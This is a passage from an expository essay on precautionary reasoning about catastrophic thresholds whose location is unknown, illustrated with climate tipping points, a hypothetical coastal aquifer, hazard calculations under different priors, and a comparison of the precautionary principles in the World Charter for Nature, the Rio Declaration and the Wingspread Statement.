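# Precautionary reasoning about catastrophic thresholds whose location is unknown

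## What it means not to know where a threshold lies

A threshold, or tipping point, is a level of some quantity beyond which a system changes abruptly and cannot readily return to its former state. The quantity may be the air temperature over an ice sheet, the catch from a fishery or the amount of groundwater pumped from wells. Researchers often believe that a system has a threshold, or cannot rule one out, without knowing its level. This uncertainty provides a simple and powerful argument for stopping now, because the next increase might cause the collapse. Precautionary principles, which are rules for acting against a serious threat before science has established it, owe part of their appeal to such cases. But the same reasoning seems to count against almost any activity, including the precaution itself.

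Thresholds arise where a change reinforces itself. When the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. According to *Earth System tipping points and risks* (Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues, 2025), once the surface falls below a critical elevation, this process continues until the ice sheet collapses, even if global warming stops or reverses. This work is part of the 2025 Global Tipping Points Report, an international assessment published by the University of Exeter. The previous edition, Global Tipping Points (2023), defined tipping points more widely, as any threshold beyond which change becomes self-perpetuating. Some tipping points under that definition are gradual or reversible, but the precautionary argument concerns those that are abrupt and lasting.

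Irreversibility means that removing the cause does not undo the change. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, attributes this to a system having two stable states under the same conditions. Once the system has moved from one to the other, restoring the conditions that held just before the move does not bring it back. That takes a further change, which can be larger than the one that caused the collapse. For Greenland, Abrams and colleagues cite modelling by Höning and colleagues in which the ice sheet loses enough of its southern part to raise sea level by 0.4 metres. After that, it regrows fully only if greenhouse gas concentrations fall below their pre-industrial level. Even then, regrowth takes tens of thousands of years.

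A catastrophe is a loss that destroys or cripples something on which many people depend. Slow damage can add up to a catastrophe without any threshold, and a system can cross a threshold without much harm. The hard cases combine a catastrophe, a threshold and irreversibility.

### The aquifer

A farming district near the coast takes all its irrigation water from one aquifer, a body of rock that holds fresh water. Sea water fills the rock on the seaward side, and the pressure of the fresh water stops it from moving inland. Pumping lowers the water table, the level below which the ground is full of water. If the water table falls past a certain threshold, salt water permanently enters the aquifer, the wells turn brackish and farming ends. The threshold is somewhere between 0 and 100 metres below the original level, but nobody knows where. Each further metre of lowering is a step, and the hazard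 of a step is the probability that it lets the salt water in, given that no earlier step did.

The farmers cannot safely switch off the pumps. If they pump too little, the crops fail, and a bad enough failure bankrupts the farms and empties the district. Nobody knows how much pumping is needed to prevent this, so the district has a second threshold whose location is unknown, and pumping less to avoid the first brings the district closer to the second.

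Suppose instead that each extra metre of pumping depth only added 1,000 euros a year to the electricity bill. The district could pump to 50 metres, look at the bill and decide whether the fifty-first metre was worth the money. The cost of the last metre would be a good guide to the cost of the next, and the farmers could correct a mistake the following season. But if salt enters at 61 metres, the district would see no difference between the tenth metre and the sixtieth, so it would have no warning before going one metre deeper.

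Economists have studied problems very close to this one. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Tsur and Zemel on salt water entering groundwater, and analyses the problem of someone drawing on a reserve that rises and falls by chance and collapses at an unknown level. While the reserve is above its lowest past level, drawing on it carries no immediate danger of collapse and gives no information about where the threshold lies. The danger and the information both come when the reserve reaches a new low. If the district's water table once fell to a depth of 40 metres and has since recovered to 30, pumping it back down towards 40 is safe but teaches the farmers nothing about the threshold. Pumping it below 40 metres could cross the threshold, and the farmers would learn whether it had. This holds only if salt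 shows up in the wells as soon as the water table crosses the threshold.

### Four gaps in knowledge

The district may not know whether a threshold exists, where it lies, how bad crossing it would be, or whether the water table has already crossed it. Climate science has examples of all four gaps in knowledge, which remain large after decades of well-funded research.

Arctic summer sea ice shows that a suspected threshold may turn out not to exist. White ice reflects sunlight and dark water absorbs it, so researchers once expected the loss of ice to become self-sustaining past some point. Later work found opposing feedbacks that dampen the loss, and Abrams and colleagues now have high confidence that the summer ice has no tipping point and shrinks roughly in proportion to warming. Opinion on the winter ice has moved the other way, from "not a tipping system" in 2023 to "uncertain" in 2025.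 *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) describes an extensive meta-analysis that rarely detected threshold responses in field data. That result should lower one's confidence in thresholds only somewhat, because a short record can easily miss a threshold, and long, good records are so scarce that most research on ecological tipping points relies on models.

Scientists can be confident that a threshold exists but still be very uncertain about where it lies. The table gives threshold estimates from Abrams and colleagues for ice sheets and from Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* for coral reefs, in degrees of global warming above the pre-industrial level. Present warming is about 1.4°C.

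| System | Estimated range of the threshold | Present warming |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1–1.5°C | inside the range |
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8–3.4°C | inside the range |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1–3°C | inside the range |
| East Antarctica, ice resting below sea level | 2–6°C | below the range |
| East Antarctica, remaining ice | 6–10°C | below the range |

More research does not always narrow such a range. The upper end for Greenland was 3°C in 2023, and Abrams and colleagues raised it after Petrini and colleagues published simulations in which the ice sheet melts almost completely at 3.2–3.4°C. Abrams and colleagues also think the lower end for West Antarctica, 1°C, may be too high to count as a safe long-term limit. They suggest a precautionary limit of 0.5°C, which the world has already passed.

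The severity of crossing a threshold is uncertain partly because the collapse may be only partial. Lohmann points to simulations in which Greenland has four alternative stable states, including some in which only the northern or only the southern ice is gone. For West Antarctica, Abrams and colleagues estimate an eventual sea-level rise of 3 to 5 metres, depending on how much of the ice sheet collapses. The effects of such changes on societies are even harder to estimate. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* acknowledges that its account of those effects relies heavily on inference from research on climate impacts in general. In the aquifer, similarly, the salt might spoil every well or only those nearest the sea.

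A threshold can be crossed without anyone noticing because large systems respond slowly. Greenland's ice would take between 1,000 and 10,000 years to melt, so it could pass its threshold long before anyone saw the difference. Modelling by Bett and colleagues suggests that the ice in the Amundsen Sea sector of West Antarctica may already have passed a tipping point, while Hill and colleagues found that it had not yet done so. *Case Studies* likewise "cannot exclude" that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth, has already passed one. Décamps and colleagues cite economic models that include this delay between a hidden crossing and a visible catastrophe. In the district, salt might creep inland for ten years before anyone tasted it, so ten years of fresh water would be poor evidence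 of safety. However, a hidden crossing is not always final, because a slow system can survive a temporary excursion past its threshold if the pressure on it falls again soon enough.

### Why past data locate a threshold poorly

Some researchers have tried to locate a system's threshold before it tips by looking for an effect called critical slowing down. As a system loses stability, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow and each measurement becomes more like the one before. If these signs strengthen steadily, researchers can extend the trend to estimate when stability will run out. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen did this for the AMOC in 2023, using a record of North Atlantic surface temperatures that begins in 1870. They concluded that a collapse was most likely between 2037 and 2109, with 95% confidence.

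Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested this kind of inference on a system that cannot tip. They generated 10,000 artificial records from an equation with no threshold, added a drifting average and slowly changing noise, and applied three methods for predicting when a system will tip. The correct answer was always "never", but Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's method gave a definite date every time. A second method, which extends the trend in the resemblance between successive measurements, was right in about a quarter of cases, and a third, designed to allow for changing noise, was right in about half.

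Real records have further problems. Early ocean measurements are sparse, and some procedures for filling the gaps pull the missing values towards the average. This makes fluctuations in the early decades look too small, and their apparent growth over time can be mistaken for a loss of stability. No one has a direct record of the AMOC's strength over 150 years, so researchers infer it from surface temperatures, and there are several defensible ways to do so. When Ben-Yami and colleagues included the observational uncertainties in the calculation, the possible tipping dates ranged from 2050 to infinity.

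Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, asked whether the record favours a threshold at all. The equation behind the 2037–2109 estimate contains a tipping point whatever values its parameters take. They replaced it with a slightly more general equation that may or may not have one. The new equation fitted the record at least as well, and its best fit showed the circulation weakening smoothly with no collapse. They then used this fitted equation to generate 1,000 artificial records and analysed them with the original method, which again predicted a collapse around the middle of the century. The historical data therefore do not establish where a threshold lies or whether one exists.

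The threshold is hard to locate because every observation comes from the near side of it. The standard equation for a tipping point is a good approximation only close to that point, and nobody knows whether the observed system is close. The water in the district's wells is fresh down to 40 metres, but there could be salt at 41 metres, at 95 metres or not at all. Lohmann adds that forecasters of earthquakes or market crashes can check their methods against past events, but that nobody can do this for a climate collapse caused by humans.

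None of this makes a collapse less likely. Ben-Yami and colleagues argue that detecting a loss of stability takes fewer assumptions than dating a collapse, and they regard the evidence that the AMOC has become less stable as significant. Lohmann is more doubtful that a loss of stability can be detected. In several models, the strength of the circulation shows no warning signs before the circulation collapses, and when conditions change as fast as they do now, warning signs may appear long after the point of no return.

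A threshold may also not be a single number. Abrams and colleagues describe systems that tip at average levels that would otherwise be safe, because conditions change too quickly or a chance event such as a marine heatwave pushes them over. The aquifer story leaves out these complications because salt enters at one fixed depth, however fast the farmers pump and whatever the weather.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

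Decision theorists sort such gaps by how much a person knows about outcomes and their probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses "risk" for cases where a person knows the possible outcomes and can give them probabilities. If 2% of the district's pumps have broken down each year for decades, a given pump has a 2% risk of failing next year. Under uncertainty, the person knows the outcomes but has no usable probabilities. The farmers know that the next metre will either let in salt or not, but they may have no better grounds for a probability of 1% than for 20%. Under ignorance, the person does not know all the outcomes. The district worries about salted wells and failed harvests, but deep pumping might have a third outcome that nobody has thought of.

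Most of the climate thresholds above fall under uncertainty, with some ignorance about the consequences. A range of 0.8–3.4°C doesn't show which values within it are more probable. Abrams and colleagues accept this, and in a prototype register of tipping risks they sort the dangers by temperature, whereas governments normally sort them by likelihood.

One can still assign probabilities to the possible locations of the threshold. A prior is the set of probabilities someone assigns before the next observation. The simplest prior for the aquifer treats all depths alike, giving each of the 100 metres a probability of 1%. A hydrologist who suspects that the salt is near would give the shallow metres a higher probability, and the well records might not show which prior is right.

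The AMOC dispute shows how much the choice can matter. The calculation that gave 2037–2109 included a penalty on certain values of one parameter, and Morr and colleagues point out that this penalty worked like a highly informative prior. Without it, the same equation and temperatures gave an interval of 2042–5108. When they substituted a weaker prior, the interval became 2055–2512.

An expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and when the outcomes are losses it is called the expected loss. If a plan to pump deeper has a 10% chance of letting in the salt, and salt would cost the district 50 million euros, the expected loss from salt is 5 million euros. The 10% came from a prior, and someone with a different prior would get a different expected loss from the same well data. The prior also determines the hazard of each further step, which changes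 as the water table falls and no salt appears.

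## How an unknown threshold becomes an argument against the next step

A farmer who wants the district to stop pumping deeper can make the case without putting a number on the hazard. The argument has five premises:

1. The system may have a threshold.
2. Nobody knows where the threshold lies, so the next step may cross it.
3. Crossing it would be a catastrophe that nobody could undo.
4. The activity moves the system towards the threshold.
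5. Nobody may take any chance, however small, of causing such a catastrophe.

The conclusion is that nobody may take the next step. It follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep pumping has to reject at least one of them.

The claim that a threshold "may" exist can rest on a well-understood mechanism or only on the fact that nobody has ruled one out. Such a mechanism supports a threshold for the Greenland ice sheet, but many suspected thresholds in ecosystems have less evidence. Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues found little sign of thresholds in more than 4,600 field experiments. A reply, *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces* (2021), argues that this finding is consistent with many ecosystems having thresholds. Even if it is, the finding is not evidence for a threshold in any particular place.

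Not knowing where the threshold lies is a reason to avoid the next step only if the threshold could lie within that step. For example, the estimated range for the threshold for losing most of East Antarctica's ice is far above present warming, so if that range is right, the next tenth of a degree will not cross it.

Models also differ in how certain catastrophe is once the threshold is crossed. In Diekert's *Threatening Thresholds?* (2015), the resource collapses completely if its users overstep the threshold even slightly. In Guillouet and Martimort's *Acting in the Darkness* (2024), crossing the threshold only makes a catastrophe more likely from then on, so a decision-maker who crosses it might still have time to prepare.

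Finally, the argument requires that stopping help. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) describes two ways economists have modelled catastrophes. In some models, the danger at each moment depends only on the current state of the system, so the catastrophe comes sooner or later and restraint can only delay it or make it milder. In others, the threshold is fixed, so a level that has proved safe stays safe. Diekert compares this to walking towards the edge of a cliff in the dark, where anyone who stands still is out of danger. The argument for stopping is much stronger if catastrophes have fixed thresholds.

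### The rivet popper

The biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich gave the argument its best-known form in their book *Extinction* (1981). In a version Paul Ehrlich told a year earlier, which appears in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why is a butterfly like a steel rivet?*, a passenger walking out to a plane sees a man on a ladder prying rivets out of the wing. The airline pays him two dollars a rivet and sells them for three. The passenger objects that the wing will fall off sooner or later. The man replies that he has already taken out hundreds, that "nothing has happened yet" and that planes have a lot of redundancy built in. The passenger refuses to board, because the plane might fly for another ten years with 50 rivets missing or might lose its wing in a thunderstorm an hour after take-off. The rivets stand for species, and the wing for the ecosystems people depend on.

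The story is persuasive partly because its premises are easy to accept. A wing needs some of its rivets, and a crash is irreversible. The passenger also gives up little by walking away, since other people earn the few dollars from the rivets and there are other flights. The thunderstorm is another reason to distrust the man on the ladder, because a wing needs more rivets in a storm than in calm air. Hundreds of calm flights would therefore not show that it could survive a storm.

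Ecologists later took the man's appeal to redundancy seriously. If several species do the same job, such as fixing nitrogen in the soil, an ecosystem could lose some of them without any visible effect. Eisenhauer, Hines and colleagues (2023), in *Reconsidering functional redundancy in biodiversity research*, trace this hypothesis to work by Brian Walker in the early 1990s. Most early experiments seemed to support it. As researchers added species to a plot, its productivity and similar measures rose and then levelled off.

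Those experiments were mostly short. Eisenhauer and colleagues report that in longer grassland experiments, the effect of diversity grew from weak or absent after a couple of years to strong after more than four, and in some cases the levelling-off almost disappeared. This counts against the man on the ladder, but it also fits the Ehrlichs' story badly. In their story the wing breaks without warning, but if every lost species harms the ecosystem straight away, the damage is gradual and visible.

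Fischer and de Bello (2023) defend the idea of redundancy in *On the uniqueness of functional redundancy*. They point out that researchers have to weed the experimental plots to keep the number of species fixed, and that such plots poorly imitate how species are lost in nature. They also deny that redundant species are expendable. If a drought kills one nitrogen-fixing plant in a meadow, a hardier one can take over, but only if it still grows there. Paul Ehrlich and Walker took much the same view in 1998, arguing that redundancy helps ecosystems withstand shocks but doesn't make it safe to lose species.

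Redundancy seems to vary between systems. *The Identification of Patterns in the Relation Between Biodiversity and Mutualistic Ecosystem* covers models of 24 ecosystems. In some of them, the loss of any species shifted the tipping point, while in others some species could be removed without shifting it. Pollination and seed-dispersal networks were more likely than host-parasite networks to have such species.

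Redundancy therefore moves the threshold further away without showing where it is. If the wing has 500 spare rivets, the first 500 removals are harmless, but the man doesn't know whether he has reached the fiftieth or the five-hundredth. The conservation scientist Peter Kareiva accepts the metaphor in Discover's *Do We Really Need to Protect Every Species From Extinction?* He argues that since nobody knows how many rivets can go, people should protect ecosystem functions, such as shielding a coast from waves, instead of trying to save every species. This works only if they can see a function weakening in time to act.

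### The hazard of the next step

The man on the ladder and the passenger disagree about what hundreds of harmless removals show about the next one. Working out what they show requires a prior for the threshold's location. The uniform prior gives each of the aquifer's 100 metres a 1% probability of containing the threshold.

Suppose that the district has lowered the water table by 40 metres, and that salt would have shown up at once if the water table had crossed the threshold. The threshold is then not in the first 40 metres. The other 60 metres were equally probable before and still are, so each now has a probability of 1/60. Lowering the water table by another 5 metres has a hazard of 5/60, or 8.3%. The first 5 metres had a hazard of only 5%. In general,

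h = (next level − highest safe level) / (upper bound − highest safe level),

where h is the hazard of the step, levels are metres of lowering, and the upper bound is the deepest point at which the threshold could lie.

Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, apply this formula to global temperature. In their main case, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature reached so far and 4.27°C of warming since 1900. They put warming in 2005 at about 0.7°C. From there, a further tenth of a degree has a hazard of 2.8%, and from 3°C the same increase has a hazard of 7.9%. When they raise the upper bound from 3°C to 9°C, the hazard of the first tenth of a degree above the 2005 level falls from 4.4% to 1.2%.

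So far the district has assumed that a threshold exists. Suppose the farmers begin with even odds that there is none, and think that if there is one, it is equally likely to lie in any of the 100 metres. Each metre then starts with a probability of 0.5%, and the first 5 metres have a hazard of 2.5%. The farmers had an 80% chance of reaching 40 metres without salt. The next 5 metres held 2.5% of the original probability, so their hazard is now 2.5/80, or 3.1%. The probability that there is no threshold has also risen, from 50% to 62.5%. After 40 metres without salt, the farmers are more confident that there is no threshold, but the next 5 metres are more dangerous than the first 5 were.

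A uniform prior that ran down to 200 metres would also give 3.1%, because half of its probability would lie below 100 metres. If nobody will ever pump below 100 metres, a threshold there affects the district no more than having no threshold would. Lemoine and Traeger make the same point about their model. Without a tipping point, their best policy would let warming peak at 3.33°C, so the probability that the threshold lies above that level has the same effect as a chance that there is no threshold. On their figures, that chance is about 27% in 2005.

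A safe step reveals only that the threshold is not in the stretch just covered. Diekert emphasises that it doesn't show how close the threshold is, because it leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining locations unchanged. Going more slowly therefore doesn't help. If the district lowers the water table from 40 to 45 metres one metre at a time, the risks of the successive steps are 1/60, 1/59, 1/58, 1/57 and 1/56. The chance of getting through all five is 55/60, the same as in one step. Slow pumping would reduce the danger only if there were some warning at the wells before the salt came in.

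### What a safe record shows

The hazard rose in these examples because of the shape of the prior. Diekert gives a formula that works for any prior. If F(x) is the prior probability that the threshold lies at or above depth x, a step from a safe depth s to a greater depth s + d has the hazard

h = [F(s + d) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)].

The numerator is the prior probability that the threshold lies in the new stretch, and the denominator is the prior probability that it lies anywhere below the safe depth. The denominator shrinks as the water table falls, so the hazard rises if each deeper metre is at least as likely to contain the threshold as the one before. If deeper metres are less likely to contain it, the hazard may rise, stay level or fall, depending on how quickly their probability declines.

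Different facts about the rock would justify different priors. Suppose a layer of clay keeps out the sea, and salt enters when the water table falls to the first crack in the clay. If the farmers know there is exactly one crack somewhere in the 100 metres, the uniform prior is right. Every safe metre leaves fewer places where the crack could be, so the hazard rises.

Now suppose that cracks are scattered at random down through the clay, and that the farmers know how common they are. They then learn nothing about the next five metres from finding no crack in the previous forty, just as a run of heads doesn't change the odds on the next toss of a fair coin. This gives an exponential prior, under which the hazard of a step never changes.

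If the farmers don't know how common the cracks are, a safe record also lowers their estimate of the next step's hazard. Suppose the clay is equally likely to be poor, with a 20% hazard for every 5 metres, or sound, with a 1% hazard. The first 5 metres then have a hazard of 10.5%. Poor clay would have let in salt by 40 metres about five times out of six, so if no salt has appeared by then, the farmers can be 85% confident that the clay is sound. The hazard of the next 5 metres is then only 3.9%. If the clay could have many different qualities, some of them extremely good, the prior has a long tail, with a substantial probability that the threshold lies at a great depth.

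The table gives the hazard of a 5-metre step under four priors. Under the uniform, exponential and long-tailed priors, the district has an even chance of reaching the threshold within 50 metres. The chance that the threshold lies beyond 100 metres is 25% under the exponential prior and 33% under the long-tailed one.

| Prior | 0 to 5 metres | 40 to 45 metres | 80 to 85 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform down to 100 metres | 5.0% | 8.3% | 25.0% |
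| Even odds of no threshold, otherwise uniform | 2.5% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| Exponential: chance of reaching depth x safely is 2^(−x/50) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Long-tailed: chance of reaching depth x safely is 50/(50 + x) | 9.1% | 5.3% | 3.7% |

The fact that nothing has gone wrong so far is therefore a reason to fear the next step less under one of these priors and more under the other two. The chance of reaching 40 metres without salt was 60% under the uniform prior, 57% under the exponential and 56% under the long-tailed one, so finding fresh water in the wells barely helps to choose between them. The farmers would have to learn about the clay some other way, for instance by drilling into it or studying similar aquifers that have already failed. Economists who assume that hazards rise are also making a choice, which Liski and Salanié openly state as an assumption of their model.

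Under every prior, though, a safe record makes the rest of a plan look safer than the whole plan did at the start. Before any pumping, a plan to lower the water table to 60 metres had a 60% chance of ruining the aquifer, given the uniform prior. Once the water table has reached 40 metres safely, the rest of the plan has a 33% chance of ruining it. The man on the ladder could likewise say that his plan to remove a thousand rivets looks safer now that he has survived part of it, but he couldn't conclude that the next hundred rivets are safer to remove than the last hundred were.

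All of this assumes that a crossing would show at once. Liski and Salanié allow for a random delay, and they use the term "legacy of the past" for the probability that earlier steps have already triggered the catastrophe. Suppose that salt takes ten years on average to reach the wells, and that the district quickly lowered the water table to 40 metres ten years ago. Under the uniform prior, there was a 40% chance that this crossed the threshold. If it did, there was a 37% chance that no salt would have arrived by now. Given that the wells are still fresh, the probability that the threshold has been crossed is about 20%.

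The legacy shrinks with each year that the water stays fresh, provided the district does not pump any deeper. After 30 years it would be about 3%. After a rapid drop and a single year of fresh water, it would be 38%, barely below where it started. The age of a record therefore matters as well as its length in metres, and a long series of safe steps is much weaker evidence if most of them are recent. A large legacy also weakens the case for stopping in one way, because stopping cannot prevent a crossing that has already happened, though it may still limit the damage.

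### Why the argument can block almost anything

Suppose a farmer wants to put up a fence, and a neighbour objects that driving in the posts might crack the clay that holds back the sea. There is no evidence that fence posts do this, but nobody has ruled it out. If a bare possibility is enough, the neighbour can argue that the clay may give way at some unknown number of posts, and that each post brings the district nearer to it. This argument counts against the fence as strongly as it counts against deeper pumping. Since anyone can imagine a threshold for almost any activity, an argument that accepts imagined thresholds can be used against almost any activity.

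The argument also applies to steps of any size. Under the uniform prior, lowering the water table from 40 metres by one more millimetre has a hazard of 1 in 60,000. A rule against taking any chance forbids this, and even forbids drawing one more bucket of water if that would bring the water table to a new low. A rule that exempts steps with very small hazards needs some way of adding them up, because 60,000 one-millimetre steps would reach the bottom of the aquifer.

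Paul Ehrlich told The Christian Science Monitor that "you will never succeed, arguing for the environment rivet by rivet", because nobody can prove that the loss of one species will bring down an ecosystem. He proposed judging the practice of eliminating species as a whole. This is sensible when the steps belong to a series, as when each farmer's well makes the next one easier to approve. But it doesn't show that a single step is dangerous if no others will follow.

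The argument's most serious omission is the purpose of the activity. The passenger loses nothing that matters when the man stops removing rivets, but the farmers need the water to grow their crops. The same five premises, applied to crop failure, would forbid them from pumping less. If both choices carry some chance of catastrophe, a rule against taking any such chance forbids everything the district could do.

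### When the argument justifies stopping

The argument is much easier to defend with stronger factual premises and a weaker moral one. The farmers need positive evidence of a threshold, such as a known route for the salt or the collapse of similar aquifers nearby. The next step has to fall within the range where the threshold could plausibly lie, and holding the water table at its present level has to keep the salt out. If the pressure of the sea is rising anyway, or the salt is already on its way, stopping may achieve little. The damage must also be severe and lasting enough that the district couldn't pump deeper and repair any harm afterwards.

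Given those facts, the farmers can argue that what they would gain does not justify this particular risk of catastrophe. They no longer need to claim that every such risk is forbidden. Liski and Salanié give a condition of this kind for the case without delay, under which a planner stops when the gain from going slightly further no longer exceeds the hazard multiplied by the damage.

Suppose salt would cost the district 50 million euros and five more metres would bring in 1 million. From 40 metres, even the lowest hazard in the table, 3.1%, gives an expected loss of about 1.6 million euros, so the farmers should stop whichever of the four priors they hold. If the five metres would bring in 3 million euros, the uniform and exponential priors still favour stopping, but the other two favour going on. Farmers who agreed on every observation and price could then disagree about the next step because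 they began with different priors.

The rising hazard also means that someone can consistently accept one step and refuse a later one, though people often accuse those who want to stop of inconsistency. A farmer who accepted the first 5 metres at a hazard of 5% can refuse the same gain at 8.3% without having changed her mind about anything. If her prior is exponential or long-tailed, she needs another reason to stop, such as a smaller gain from the extra water or a greater loss if the wells fail.

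## How precautionary principles are stated

Farmers with different priors may never agree about the next step, but someone still has to decide whether to allow it. Precautionary principles are meant to guide such decisions, but they differ so much that a request rejected under one can be approved under another.

Suppose some farmers ask the district's water board for permission to lower the water table from 40 metres to 45. Several aquifers along the same coast have already turned salty, so the board has evidence that a threshold exists, but it cannot tell where. The hazard of these 5 metres ranges from 3.1% to 8.3% under the four priors considered earlier.

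The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that all precautionary principles share a three-part structure. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain the parts in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. The damage condition specifies the harm that an activity might do. The knowledge condition specifies how much must be known about the link between the activity and the harm. The remedy is the response that the principle requires when both conditions are met, which can be anything from research to a ban.

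A precautionary principle is stronger if a lesser harm or weaker evidence triggers it, or if its remedy is more drastic. The philosopher Daniel Steel notes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Per Sandin adds a fourth element, whether the remedy is compulsory or merely allowed.

### The Charter, Rio and Wingspread

The UN General Assembly adopted the *World Charter for Nature* in 1982 by 111 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. Its eleventh principle sets stricter rules for more dangerous activities. People must avoid activities that are "likely to cause irreversible damage to nature". Activities "likely to pose a significant risk to nature" need an exhaustive examination first, and their proponents must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. These activities "should not proceed" where their "potential adverse effects are not fully understood". Activities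 that "may disturb nature" need only an assessment and careful planning.

The rule on irreversible damage doesn't apply to the farmers' request, because a hazard of 8.3% or less doesn't make the damage likely, but the rule on risky activities does, because granting the request is likely to pose a significant risk. Even if the farmers could show that the extra crops were worth the danger, that rule would still prohibit the activity unless its effects were fully understood. Nobody fully understands the effects of moving towards a threshold whose location is unknown, so the ban would last until someone located it, which might never happen.

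In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) calls this ban apparently the first international recognition of a strong precautionary principle. He quotes only the final clause, which makes the rule look stronger than it is. On its own, that clause might forbid the farmer's fence, since nobody fully understands what fence posts do to clay. The full rule doesn't apply to the fence, because nobody has reason to think fence posts are likely to pose a significant risk.

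Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is much weaker. Where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for delaying "cost-effective measures". The principle therefore doesn't cover harm that is both minor and reparable, or measures that cost too much for what they achieve. The word "full" weakens it further, because read literally it stops officials from demanding complete certainty but perhaps not from demanding 95% certainty.

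Turner and Hartzell point out that anyone can comply with this sentence without taking precautions, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their excuse. Governments accept a duty to apply a "precautionary approach", but only "according to their capabilities", and only the sentence about certainty explains what the approach involves. The water board could therefore grant the request because the district needs the crops, or refuse it because the aquifer is too valuable to risk, but it could not grant the request merely because nobody has proved that salt will enter.

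The Wingspread Statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *SEHN Statements*, came out of a January 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to human health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It doesn't require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. The participants also placed the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity and called for an open, democratic process that examines every alternative, including no action.

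This is stronger than Rio because it requires people to act, but it's unclear what they must do. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of precautionary measure. The board could refuse the request (abstinence). It could make the harm less likely by pumping fresh water back into the ground near the coast, or limit the harm by building a barrier to protect the inland wells. It could also have the farmers pay into a fund for a desalination plant, which would repair some of the damage afterwards. The main sentence of the statement doesn't favour any of these measures, so by itself it doesn't forbid the pumping. The sentence on the burden of proof could forbid it, depending on how much proof the board expects.

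### What a principle is for

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies precautionary principles by function. Some are rules for choosing an act, as the Charter's ban is. Several philosophers have proposed maximin as the precautionary rule for choosing, which means taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Others prefer minimax regret. Steel objects that the precautionary principle can't be both rules, because they often lead to different choices.

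Other principles concern how to weigh evidence. Researchers usually take more care to avoid false positives (reporting a link that doesn't exist) than false negatives (missing a real one), because false positives would otherwise build up in the body of knowledge. But a regulator who misses a real danger may do much more harm than one who raises a false alarm, so some philosophers think regulators should prefer false alarms. The German philosopher Hans Jonas wanted decision-makers to give prophecies of doom "greater heed" than prophecies of bliss, though Turner and Hartzell complain that he didn't say how much greater.

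John Harris and Søren Holm object that systematically discounting the evidence on one side distorts a person's beliefs. One reply is that a regulator can act on a cautious assumption without believing it. Toxicologists often take a dose that proved acceptable in animals and divide it by 100 to set a limit for people, without claiming that people are 100 times as sensitive. If the shallowest failure along the district's coast came at 80 metres, the board could halve that figure and adopt 40 metres as a working limit. It would then refuse the request, provided it also had a rule against exceeding working limits.

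The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, because whoever bears it will probably lose. According to the encyclopedia, Wingspread requires proponents to meet some standard of proof, and critics are mistaken in reading it as a demand that they prove their activity safe with absolute certainty. Suppose the board requires the farmers to show a hazard below 5%. They pass if the board gives even odds that there is no threshold, and fail under the other three priors. If opponents instead had to show a hazard above 5%, the result would also depend on the prior. The wells cannot show which prior is right, so neither side could meet its burden without new evidence. Putting the burden on the farmers gives them a reason to pay for test drilling, whereas letting them pump until someone proves harm gives them a reason not to look for evidence of it.

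Steel's main proposal, the Meta-Precautionary Principle, instead restricts the choice of decision rules, which is why it is "meta". Under this principle, decision-makers should not treat uncertainty as a reason to do nothing about a serious threat to the environment. A regulator setting a limit for arsenic in drinking water should therefore avoid any rule that lets scientific uncertainty prevent action, but the principle does not determine whether the limit should be 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion.

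The main rule Steel wants to exclude is cost-benefit analysis used alone, which justifies a precaution only once someone has shown that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. If the board had to wait until everyone agreed on a prior, it might never restrict pumping. Rough calculations can avoid this problem because they don't require the board to establish the probabilities first. For example, when the extra water was worth only 1 million euros, all four priors favoured stopping, so the board could refuse the request without choosing among them.

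Steel wants one principle to guide decisions, set standards of evidence and restrict the choice of rules. Manson objects to this in his *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Steel's book, *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, because he worries that the same harm would be counted two or three times. In the district, hydrologists might halve the estimated safe depth as a precaution, and the board might then apply a cautious decision rule to the halved figure. Whether this is too cautious depends on whether the board knows about the first margin when it adds the second.

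### Consistency, efficiency and reasonable measures

For Steel, a "version" of the principle is any statement on which a particular harm, with a particular level of evidence, justifies a particular precaution. One of his examples would ban any activity that might possibly lead to irreversible harm. Another would replace an activity with a feasible alternative if some scientific evidence indicated that it would lead to such harm. A decision-maker can choose different versions for different problems, subject to two demands:

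- **Consistency:** the version that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that can be consistently recommended, the less costly ones are preferable.

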